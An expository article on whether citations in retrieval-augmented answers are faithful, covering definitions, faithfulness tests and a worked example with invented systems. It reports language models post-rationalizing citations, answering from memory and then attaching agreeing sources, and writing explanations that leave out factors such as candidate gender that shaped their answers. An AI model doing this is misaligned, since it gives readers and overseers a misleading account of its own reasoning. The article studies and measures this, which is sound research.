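# Faithful Citations in Retrieval-Augmented Answers: Necessary Conditions and How to Test Them

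## What a citation in a retrieval-augmented answer claims

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to produce text. On its own, such a model answers from what it learned in training. A RAG system first searches a document collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or the open web, for short pieces of text (passages) and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes its answer, usually with numbered markers or links that point to particular passages. Developers hope this will reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, and give readers something to check.

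*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for grading citations, describes retrieval-augmented answering as two functions, shown here with slightly different letters. A retriever takes the document collection D and the question q and returns a set of passages, A = Retriever(D, q), which together form the context. A generator takes A and q and returns a response R with citations C, so that (R, C) = Generator(A, q). Each statement in the response may have its own citations, each of which refers to a passage in A.

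In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) used a fairly typical system. They split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) and put the page title in front of each chunk. For each question, a keyword search retrieved 30 chunks, a second model reranked them, and the language model received the top five. Nothing forces the language model to use those five chunks. It can still answer from what it learned in training, which will often agree with the chunks when the fact is well known.

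### How a citation gets attached

Systems add citations at different points. In what Wallat and colleagues call generate-then-retrieve, the model answers without any passages, and the system then searches for documents that support the answer. In retrieve-then-generate with a later search, the model has passages when it writes but doesn't include citation markers, and the system runs a second, independent search for something to cite. In direct citation, the model writes the markers itself, along with the claims, because it was prompted or trained to.

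A search that runs after the answer is written cannot show how the model produced it. The search uses only the finished text, so it would return the same document whether the model had copied the sentence from a passage, recalled it or made it up. In generate-then-retrieve, the model had no passages, so everything in the answer came from memory. Where the model did have passages, the later search may well find the one it used, because both searches look for text on the same subject, but that would be a coincidence, and a reader could not tell. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both designs "unfaithful to the model by design".

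With direct citation, one process writes both the claim and the marker, so the marker could carry information about where the claim came from. But Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that writing citations along with the answer does not guarantee their faithfulness. Direct citation can also involve several steps. Command-R+, which Cohere trained specifically for RAG and which Wallat and colleagues used in their experiments, predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. Wallat and colleagues reasonably count this as direct citation, although the model drafts the complete answer before it writes the first marker.

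Anthropic's citation feature for its Claude models also uses direct citation. According to *Citations*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of November 2026, the system splits ordinary documents into sentences, the model outputs citations in a standard format, and software converts these into quoted text and a location in the document. Anthropic adds in a worked code example that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations the developer did not supply.

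The meaning of such a citation is less settled. Anthropic's documentation describes citations that "support" a claim, while its launch announcement promised citations for "any claims derived from the source material". Spring, a programming framework with a connector to Claude, makes a stronger claim of the second kind. Its *Class Citation* describes citations as indicating which parts of the documents "were referenced when generating the response". "Support" is a relation between two texts, while "derived" and "referenced when generating" concern what the model did, and Anthropic's documentation describes no step that would check what the model did. The documentation's own example shows the difficulty. The document consists of the sentences "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the user asks for the two colors, and the response cites a sentence for each. Any current language model could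 name those colors without the document, so the citations don't show whether the model used it.

Google's generated answers in Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are harder to classify. In *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners (copy of May 2026), Google says the system may run several related searches to develop a response, which is ordinary RAG. It adds that its models identify more supporting pages while the response is being generated, which lets it display a wider set of links. Those extra pages look more like the product of a later search, although Google does not say whether the model reads them before writing the sentences they accompany. Google describes the pages only as supporting the response. Its help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, likewise presents the links as "supporting information" for double-checking, and it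 would be unwise to treat them as more than that.

### Support and origin

A scholar's footnote usually means that the source supports the sentence and that the scholar got the claim from that source. Readers who interpret citations in a generated answer the same way will assume both. Support, which many papers call citation correctness, means that the cited passage states or implies the claim. Origin, or provenance, refers to what the model used to produce the claim, whether a particular passage or its memory.

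Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that two research communities had been using "attribution" for these two different things, and they defined each. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a claim c with the content of a source a. The score v(c, a) is 1 if a corroborates c and 0 if it does not, where "corroborate" may mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or entailment (the claim follows logically from the source). This definition does not involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

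Contributive attribution concerns how much a source mattered to one particular model when it produced the claim. Worledge and colleagues give a counterfactual definition for training data, comparing the model with one that never saw the source in training. In an appendix, they extend the definition to material in the prompt, which is the version relevant to RAG. Let y′ be the answer the model would give if passage a were missing from the context. Under the output-based variant of the definition, a contributed to c if y′ no longer corroborates c.

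The running example is the diameter of the Moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometers. If the model would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers" without the source, then the source contributed to the answer. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because that is the same fact in different units.

The two kinds of attribution serve different needs. Worledge and colleagues imagine a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract. Corroborative sources let the lawyer confirm that the contract follows local law, even if the model never saw those sources. Contributive sources would show whether the model took terms from contracts written for another state.

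Even in careful work, it is easy to confuse whether a passage supports a statement with whether the model took the statement from that passage. Xu and colleagues rightly say that a statement from memory has no citable passage, as when an answer gives the molecular formula of phenol but the passages give only its molar mass. Human annotators in their study attributed 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages and only 3.1% to memory. But the annotators sorted statements by whether the passages contained the content, so a fact that the model recalled would count as retrieved if a passage also contained it. The 3.1% therefore measures support and does not show how often the models answered from memory.

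### A citation as an explanation

Researchers who study explanations of model behavior faced this problem before citation researchers did, and they have terms for it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Wallat and colleagues take this criterion for faithfulness from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. A sensible account of a decision may have nothing to do with how the model reached it, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters see the explanation but not the process. Qing Lyu and colleagues draw a related distinction between the information a model encodes and the information it uses to make a prediction.

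A self-explanation is one that the model writes along with its answer. The best-known kind is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps. Wallat and colleagues treat direct citations as a special class of self-explanation, which seems right because the model itself writes the citation marker, and readers take it as an account of where the claim came from. A citation that a later search adds doesn't qualify, because a different component produced it.

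Studies of chain-of-thought have found models omitting information from their written reasoning that had evidently shaped the answer. Citations may have a similar problem, since a model learns to write citation markers the same way it learns to write anything else. If a marker looks right to a grader, that shows it is plausible, but showing that it is faithful requires separate evidence.

### The three-part definition

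Jonas Wallat, Maria Heuss, Maarten de Rijke and Avishek Anand turned this into a definition. They first posted it in December 2024 (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*) and published a revised version in July 2025 at ICTIR, a conference on information retrieval. In the published version, s is a statement in the answer, c is the claim that underlies it, and A = {a₁, …, aₙ} is the set of passages that the system retrieved as context. The citation (s, aⱼ) is faithful if:

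- aⱼ ∈ A, meaning that the cited passage was in the context;
- aⱼ supports c;
- aⱼ causally influenced c, so that information flowed from the passage into the claim.

The 2024 version used s, the statement, throughout. The change to c, the claim, matters because the two can differ. In the answer "The Emperor Penguin is the tallest or biggest penguin in the world", the model may attach its citation marker to the single word "tallest". The statement is then that one word, while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A passage about tall buildings can contain the word without supporting the claim. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built a system for analyzing corporate sustainability reports, adopted the earlier wording in *Advancing ESG Intelligence* and wrote support as aⱼ ⊨ s, where ⊨ is the logical symbol for entailment. This is a strict reading of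 support, since it requires the statement to be true whenever the passage is.

Some conditions are much harder to check than others. Software can check membership in the context, and a system like Anthropic's guarantees it by construction. This condition rules out invented references and generate-then-retrieve, where A is empty when the model writes. Checking support takes judgment, but anyone who has the claim and the passage can try to do it. Causal influence is a relation between the passage and a computation, so it can't be seen in the finished text. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and no single test settles whether a citation meets it.

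A claim does not have to be true for its citation to be faithful. If the model relies on a mistaken passage and cites it, the citation is still faithful.

The definition also places no condition on why the model or system chose the citation. Suppose a model writes a claim from a passage, and a later search happens to return the same passage. All three conditions hold, although Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Under Van Dort and Heuss's stricter formulation, a citation should occur only when the model's computation used the document to construct the answer. This is a requirement on how the system generally behaves, not just on one pair of claim and passage. The three conditions are enough to judge whether a given citation is faithful, but someone deciding whether to trust a system should want the stricter property, because a system that is right by luck on one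 question may not be right on the next.

### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and the answer "Berlin." In their diagram, the model's memory contains this fact in every case. The cases differ in the passage and in whether the model used it.

| Cited passage | Supports the claim? | Influenced the claim? | Result |
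|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Yes | No | Correct but unfaithful |
| "Berlin has the best night-life" | No | No | Wrong and unfaithful |
| Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes | Related context, unfaithful |

When a citation is faithful, the model takes the answer from the passage and cites the passage for that reason. Under Lyu's distinction, the model's ability to answer from memory does not count against the citation, as long as the model used the passage.

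In the correct but unfaithful case, the model produces "Berlin" from memory, then finds a passage that agrees and cites it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation are identical to those in the faithful case, so a grader who compares the claim with the passage will pass both, as will a careful human reader.

The night-life passage shows how shallow the fitting can be. The model already has its answer, and it cites the passage because it contains the word "Berlin". A check of support would catch this error, since good night-life does not make a city a capital. But the same word matching could have led the model to the passage that does support the claim, and the citation would then have passed the check. According to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a citation that follows matching words is no evidence of where the answer came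 from, even when the cited passage supports the claim.

The passage about Bonn has the opposite defect. It helped the model reach its answer but does not state that Berlin is the capital, so the citation has origin but not support. It fails the definition even though it involves no post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues also give an example of a plain error, in which the model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that names Bonn as the capital.

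### Why origin matters to a reader who checks

For a short, clear fact and a source that the reader can open and judge, it is enough that the source supports the answer. If a reliable passage says that Berlin is the capital, the reader has good grounds to believe it, however the model arrived at the answer.

It is weaker where the passages are long, technical or in conflict. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training data and attaches a document that happens to confirm the answer. Suppose the context also held a passage reporting a dangerous interaction. A model that worked from the passages would have had to account for it, but one that already had its answer needs only a passage that agrees. A reader who checks the citation will find agreement and may never see the other passage because, as Xu and colleagues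 note, commercial systems such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot show only the retrieved sources they cite.

The passage in such a case gives the answer some support, but less than it seems to. The reader takes the agreement between answer and source as confirmation, but the model selected the source because it agreed. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes such a passage as "evidence lacking confirmatory power". How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on the method of counting. Of the claims they could test, Abbas and colleagues traced between 1.2% and 15.7% to memory, while Wallat and colleagues, using a different test, reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

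Many readers also check only the publisher's name and don't read the source. Wallat and colleagues want citations to let users judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, but a medical journal's good reputation supports a claim only if the claim came from the journal. Answers must also come from the sources if they are to stay current. An organization that corrects a document in its collection expects the answers to change with it, and a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old one. The practical harm from misplaced trust is less certain. There is evidence that explanations can raise users' trust even when they mislead, though Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations still needs testing.

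They propose that a model answering from memory should leave the claim uncited or name "model memory" as the source. Readers would then at least know which claims they need to check elsewhere.

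## Why no single test settles whether a citation is faithful

Of the three conditions in Wallat and colleagues' definition, only causal influence has no direct check. Researchers who study explanations of model behavior have spent years looking for one. They worked mostly on prose explanations, but many of the same difficulties arise when the explanation is a citation marker.

### Definitions of faithfulness

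In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) evaluated faithfulness and found no consistent, formal definition. Researchers tested for a property they thought a good explanation should have, and that property differed from paper to paper. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, whose merits they left for later work.

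The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The assumption is wrong for a single question to a RAG system, because one model can read "Berlin" in a passage while another recalls it from training, and both will give the same answer with the same citation. The assumption is easier to defend across all possible inputs, because the two models would give different answers if the passage named another city. Many citation tests depend on finding an input like that.

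The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof might require checking the entire input space. Testing whether a citation changes when an irrelevant passage is added relies on this assumption.

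The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It justifies erasure tests, in which a researcher deletes the parts that an explanation marks as important and expects the decision to change. Removing a cited passage is a larger-scale erasure test. But independence is doubtful in RAG because two retrieved passages often state the same fact, so deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged.

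Jacovi and Goldberg also warn evaluators against judging faithfulness by whether the model's answers are correct, because a faithful method must explain its mistakes as well. They warn against assuming that a method is faithful because of its design, which also applies when a vendor describes citations as built into the generation process. Measuring whether users do better with the explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, without learning anything about how the model reached its answer.

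Qing Lyu, Marianna Apidianaki and Chris Callison-Burch later surveyed explanation methods in NLP, and Wallat and colleagues take much of their framework from that survey. They cite it for the observation that faithfulness still has no universally accepted formal definition and that authors often make up their own. The survey sorts evaluations into six families:

- axiomatic evaluation, which checks principles that a faithful explanation should satisfy;
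- predictive power, or whether the explanation helps to predict the model's decisions;
- robustness to small changes in the input;
- perturbation, which alters the parts that the explanation names and looks for an effect;
- white-box evaluation, which compares the explanation with a process that is already known;
- human perception, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measures plausibility.

Wallat and colleagues also cite the survey for the point that faithfulness is hard to define concretely in a way that provides a single sufficient test.

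Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will depart from what the model did on some inputs. A critic can therefore always find a counterexample, and they thought it unproductive to keep collecting them. They called for graded measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to use. These could grade a method by model and task, since it might work for film reviews and fail for question answering. They could also grade it by region of the input space, so that a user could trust the explanation of one decision even if the method fails on other inputs.

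A citation only names a passage, without describing how the model used it, so the argument from lost information is weaker for citations than for explanations of whole decisions. Grading faithfulness by degree still makes sense for citations, because a passage can influence a claim a little or a lot, and because anyone choosing between systems needs to know how often each one's citations are faithful.

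### Why the process is hard to observe

Nobody can label citations as faithful or unfaithful just by looking at them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to supply such labels, they would not need the explanation. Without labels, researchers cannot measure a test's accuracy in the usual way, and Wallat and colleagues name this lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to further research.

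The finished text cannot show whether a citation is faithful, because a faithful run and a post-rationalized run, in which the model answers from memory and then attaches a source, can produce the same response with the same citations. Any test that takes only the question, the context and the cited response must return the same verdict for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. A stronger grading model would not remove this limit. At best, it could learn that some kinds of claim, such as famous facts, come from memory more often than others.

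An evaluator therefore needs either more runs with altered inputs or access to the model's internals. With more runs, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as influence. In 2024, Wallat and colleagues required that the passage "causally impacted" the statement, a phrase with several reasonable readings.

On a counterfactual reading, a passage influenced a claim if the model would not have made the claim without it. This is close to the definition by Worledge and colleagues in the previous section. Suppose a model copies the Moon's diameter from a passage but would have given the same figure without it. On this reading the passage had no influence, even though the model copied the figure from it. Philosophers of causation call such cases preemption, and they are probably common in RAG because models can produce many of the facts people ask about without retrieval.

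Under a probabilistic definition, a passage influenced a claim if it made the model more likely to make that claim. If a model gives the right diameter 70% of the time from memory and 98% of the time with the passage, the passage had some influence, and the evaluator has to decide how much is enough. A passage can also raise the probability without supplying the fact. An article about Berlin's nightlife might make "Berlin" a likelier answer to a question about Germany's capital just by repeating the name.

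On a third reading, a citation is faithful only if information from the passage reaches the words of the claim through the model's computation. This reading handles the backup case correctly, but it describes an internal process, so experiments on inputs and outputs can give only indirect evidence of it.

### Do tests of outputs measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Most tests of explanations change a model's input and compare what the model writes before and after. In Counterfactual Edits, the researcher inserts a few words into a question, and the explanation fails if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention those words. In Biasing Features, the researcher adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and the explanation fails if the model follows the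 hint without mentioning it. In Adding Mistakes, the researcher puts an error into the model's chain-of-thought, and the chain-of-thought fails if the final answer stays the same.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, which they call self-consistency. A model could compute its answer and its explanation in different ways, perhaps with different parameters, and the two could still agree. They treat self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and conclude that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model. Even then, they say, it is unclear how much the two computations can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

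The objection is right about written reasoning but weaker against some tests of citations. Chain-of-thought is supposed to describe internal steps, which no change to the prompt can reveal directly. A citation concerns the effect of an input, which the evaluator controls. If the evaluator changes a date in a passage and the model's answer changes to match, the passage had a causal effect on the answer in that run, whatever the internal steps were. The objection still applies when the answer does not change, because the evaluator cannot see why. It also applies to the citation marker, because a marker that behaves as expected across many prompts may still come from a computation unrelated to the claim.

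Parcalabescu and Frank offer an alternative, CC-SHAP, that needs no specially written edits. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the contributors to it. For each token j of the input, the Shapley value φⱼ is a weighted average of how much the model's output probability changes when token j joins different subsets of the other tokens. Dividing by the total size of all contributions gives a ratio between −1 and 1:

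rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

They compute these ratios for the answer and again for the explanation, averaging over the tokens of a longer output, and then compare the two lists:

CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E))

C(P) is the list for the prediction, C(E) is the list for the explanation, and DIV is the cosine distance between them. A score near 1 means that the model drew on the same parts of the input, in similar proportions, for both the prediction and the explanation. The exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of tokens, so the method uses a random sample of subsets, and each example still takes about four minutes.

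CC-SHAP could be adapted to citations. An evaluator would compare how much each passage contributed to the claim with how much it contributed to the citation marker, and would suspect post-rationalization if the marker depended on a passage that the claim did not depend on. But Parcalabescu and Frank state that CC-SHAP, too, is a measure of self-consistency, and they present it only as a step closer to the model's workings.

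"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" compared CC-SHAP and seven earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. It had no ground truth for whether the explanations were faithful, so it could only compare the tests with one another. The tests disagreed widely. For LLaMA 2-7b, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 1% of explanations passed the Biasing Features test and 65% passed Counterfactual Edits.

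The results for GPT-2, the weakest model, depended on each test's scoring rule. On the same task, all of its explanations passed Biasing Features and Paraphrasing (rewording the chain-of-thought). None passed Adding Mistakes, Early Answering (cutting the chain-of-thought short) or Filler Tokens (replacing it with dots). GPT-2's answers did not change in response to the edits, which Biasing Features and Paraphrasing count as a pass and the other three tests count as a failure.

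Citation tests differ in how they treat an unchanged output. When an evaluator removes a cited passage, an unchanged answer counts against the citation, but when the evaluator adds an irrelevant passage, an unchanged citation counts in its favor. A model that ignored its context altogether could score zero on the first test and perfectly on the second, so a high pass rate means little unless one knows how such a model would score.

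### Testing the tests

Finding out which tests work requires cases where the right answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two altered versions of a model, changing Rihanna's occupation to researcher in one and lawyer in the other. Both versions answer "No". The explanation that Rihanna is a researcher is faithful to the researcher version but not to the lawyer version, so a good test applied to the researcher version should score that explanation higher than the explanation that she is a lawyer.

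They call a test's success rate on such pairs its diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u really is more faithful than explanation v, and u ≻_F v means that test F ranks u above v. Random guessing would score 0.5. For most of the experiments, Zaman and Srivastava altered the models by in-context editing, which supplies the new fact in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves to fit each edit. They used four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

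In the first version of the paper, no test scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. These are the scores for the tests of chain-of-thought on two of the tasks:

| Test | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Object counting, Qwen | Object counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
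| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

On fact checking, Filler Tokens was the best test for Qwen and the worst for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight measurements, significantly in five, but its best score was only 0.609. On questions that needed multi-step reasoning, no test was significantly better than guessing.

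Some of the lowest scores may reflect ties. Counterfactual Edits, which returns only a pass or a fail, scored 0.000 on every task. Because the formula gives no credit for ties, this score means only that the test never ranked the faithful explanation higher. It may have given both explanations the same verdict each time. Scores on a continuous scale rarely tie. When Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in the model's probabilities instead of checking whether the answer flipped, the score for Filler Tokens rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen on fact checking. Anyone testing citations can apply this by recording how far the probabilities moved, where the model gives access to them, as well as whether the answer changed.

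The manufactured cases are not perfectly reliable either. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether the altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact checking, but it did so less than half the time for a task on analogies between capitals and countries, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts. CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on the analogy task with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen, but both scores are hard to interpret because the labels are in doubt.

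In the version that appeared at a conference in November 2025, Zaman and Srivastava reported a somewhat different ranking, with Filler Tokens best overall. They added that continuous scores are generally better but can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. Because the ranking changed between two versions of the paper and the results come from fairly small models, it is not a firm basis for choosing a single test. The method is still the right one, and more researchers should use it before they trust a new test.

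It is easy to build some test cases where the source of a fact is known. If a passage contains an invented fact and the model repeats it, the fact must have come from the passage. If no passage contains a fact and the model states it correctly, it almost certainly came from memory. The source is harder to determine when the fact is in both the passage and the model's memory, which is also when post-rationalization happens. A test could do very well on the easy cases and still fail on this one.

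Tests can also disagree because they use different standards for explanations. Zaman and Srivastava later found, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that other tests accepted many of the explanations that Biasing Features rejected, more than half of them in some models. They argue that Biasing Features counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though a short text has to leave out much of what the model computed. The same mistake is possible with citations. If a model draws on two passages and cites only one, the citation is incomplete, but the cited passage did influence the claim.

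### Proposals for one general measure

Other researchers think a single measure of faithfulness is possible. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares what influenced a model's answers with the influences given in its explanations. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

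To turn this into a measure, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept C is the average shift in the distribution of the model's answers Y:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question, so a score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects. Matton and colleagues pool information across questions with a statistical model to get usable estimates from limited data.

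They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

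The intervals are too wide to rank the three models, all of which are now old. The details are more useful than the totals. In a question about a patient who had collapsed, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

An evaluator could adapt this measure by replacing concepts with passages, measuring how much the answers shift when each passage changes, and correlating the shifts with how often the model cites each passage. This requires only inputs and outputs, so it would work on commercial systems. But Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and they acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Retrieved passages are often correlated because the search selected them all for the same question.

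A worse problem arises when the model answers from memory. Changing any passage then has almost no effect on the answer, so all the causal effects are close to zero. If they are exactly equal, the correlation is undefined, and if they differ only by sampling noise, it is meaningless. The measure would therefore give no usable result in the case an evaluator most wants to detect, although anyone who looked at the effects themselves would see the problem at once.

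Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the answer that the model under test gave. It then predicts the answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

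NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, NSG is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. A score of 100% would mean that the predictor was always right with explanations, and a negative score would mean that they made it less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They drew each pair from real records that differed in at most two features, because artificial edits can produce nonsensical cases. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. This result doesn't seem to come only from plausible text in general, because NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points when they replaced a model's explanation with one from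 another family's model that had given the same answer.

This average result is good evidence that models' explanations carry real information about their behavior. But between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped. Results also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

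A version for citations would test whether knowing the citations helps a predictor guess how the answer would change if a particular passage changed. Post-rationalized citations would score badly because they would lead the predictor to expect a change that doesn't occur. But a predictor that can read the passages can often tell which one contains the answer, so it might do nearly as well without the citations. Even perfectly faithful citations would then show little gain. The measure would also penalize a model that used the cited passage but could have answered from memory, since its answer would stay the same if the passage were removed. In effect, using this measure means assuming the counterfactual reading of causation without an argument for it.

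Neither Matton and colleagues nor Mayne and colleagues tested citations. The first group used multiple-choice questions. The second used questions with two possible answers and describes the extension to free text as an open problem. Either measure could be valuable for comparing systems, but an average over many questions is of limited help in judging one citation in one answer.

A single measure could also use the model's internal values. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) presents one based on activation patching, in which researchers copy these values from one run into another and observe the effect. The paper reports promising results on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but such methods require access to these values, which users of commercial systems don't have.

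### Testing what must hold if a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues more modestly propose a set of necessary conditions, each with its own test, which together approximate faithfulness. They give two examples.

The altered-passage condition is that changing the relevant information in the cited passage should make the model produce a different statement "or modify the decision-making process", for example by turning to another passage or to memory. The irrelevant-passage condition is that "adding irrelevant documents to the context should not affect the attribution", as long as the answer stays the same.

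The logic of a necessary condition runs in one direction. If every faithful citation meets a condition, then a citation that doesn't meet it is unfaithful, while one that does may be either. How much a pass is worth depends on how often unfaithful citations also pass. Let p be the share of citations that are faithful and b the share of unfaithful citations that pass the test. If all faithful citations pass, then the share of faithful citations among those that pass is

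p / (p + (1 − p) · b)

With p = 0.5 and b = 0.9, a citation that passes the test has about a 53% chance of being faithful, barely above the 50% before the test. With b = 0.1, the chance is about 91%. Checking whether the passage supports the claim has a high b for post-rationalized citations, because the model chose the passage for agreeing with the claim. A good additional test is one that post-rationalized citations usually fail.

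This also partly addresses Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint. Each test gives a yes-or-no result for one citation, and the failure rate over many citations gives a graded result for the system.

The altered-passage condition allows a model to keep its answer when the passage is altered, as long as it reaches that answer in a different way. A model that used the original passage but rejected the altered one in favor of memory therefore gives the same answers as a model that used memory all along, so outputs alone can never show that the condition has failed. In practice, evaluators drop the exception and expect the answer to change. This gives them a usable test, but some faithful citations will fail it.

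The irrelevant-passage condition has a similar weakness, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that an extra passage does not change which text the model attends to or bases its answer on, and checking this would require examining the model's internal states. If the extra passage did change how the model produced its answer, a citation that moved might accurately reflect the new process.

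### Three invented systems

A made-up example shows why the tests have to be used together. Three systems answer a question about when a bridge opened. Each receives five passages, and only passage 1 states that the bridge opened in 1931. All three answer "1931" and cite passage 1.

- The reader takes the date from passage 1 and cites passage 1 for that reason.
- The recaller knows the date from training, and then looks for a passage that states it.
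- The matcher takes the date from passage 1, but it cites whichever passage repeats the most words of the claim.

The evaluator checks support for the claim, changes the date in passage 1 to 1948, removes passage 1, and finally plants the claim's words in an irrelevant passage that doesn't date the bridge. We assume for now that neither the reader nor the matcher learned the date in training.

| System | Passage 1 supports the claim | Answer follows the altered date | Answer changes when passage 1 is gone | Citation ignores the planted words |
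|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Recaller | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Matcher | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

All three systems pass the support check. Altering or removing the passage exposes the recaller but not the matcher, because the results of both tests depend on where the claim came from, not on how the system chose the citation. Planting words exposes the matcher but not the recaller, because the recaller in this example chooses citations by looking for real support. A recaller that chose them by matching words would fail this test too.

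The matcher's original citation meets the three-part definition, but it moves when the planted passage is added. The irrelevant-passage condition therefore follows from Van Dort and Heuss's stricter requirement that a system cite a passage only because the system used it, not from the three-part definition. A citation that moves to planted words is good evidence of a careless citation method, but it doesn't show that the claim came from memory.

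If the reader also learned the date in training but still takes it from passage 1 whenever the passage is present, its citation is as faithful as before. When the evaluator removes the passage, however, the reader answers "1931" from memory and fails the test, just as the recaller does. Only altering the date in the passage can then distinguish the two, and only if the reader answers with the altered date instead of the one it learned.

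## Checking that the cited passage supports the statement

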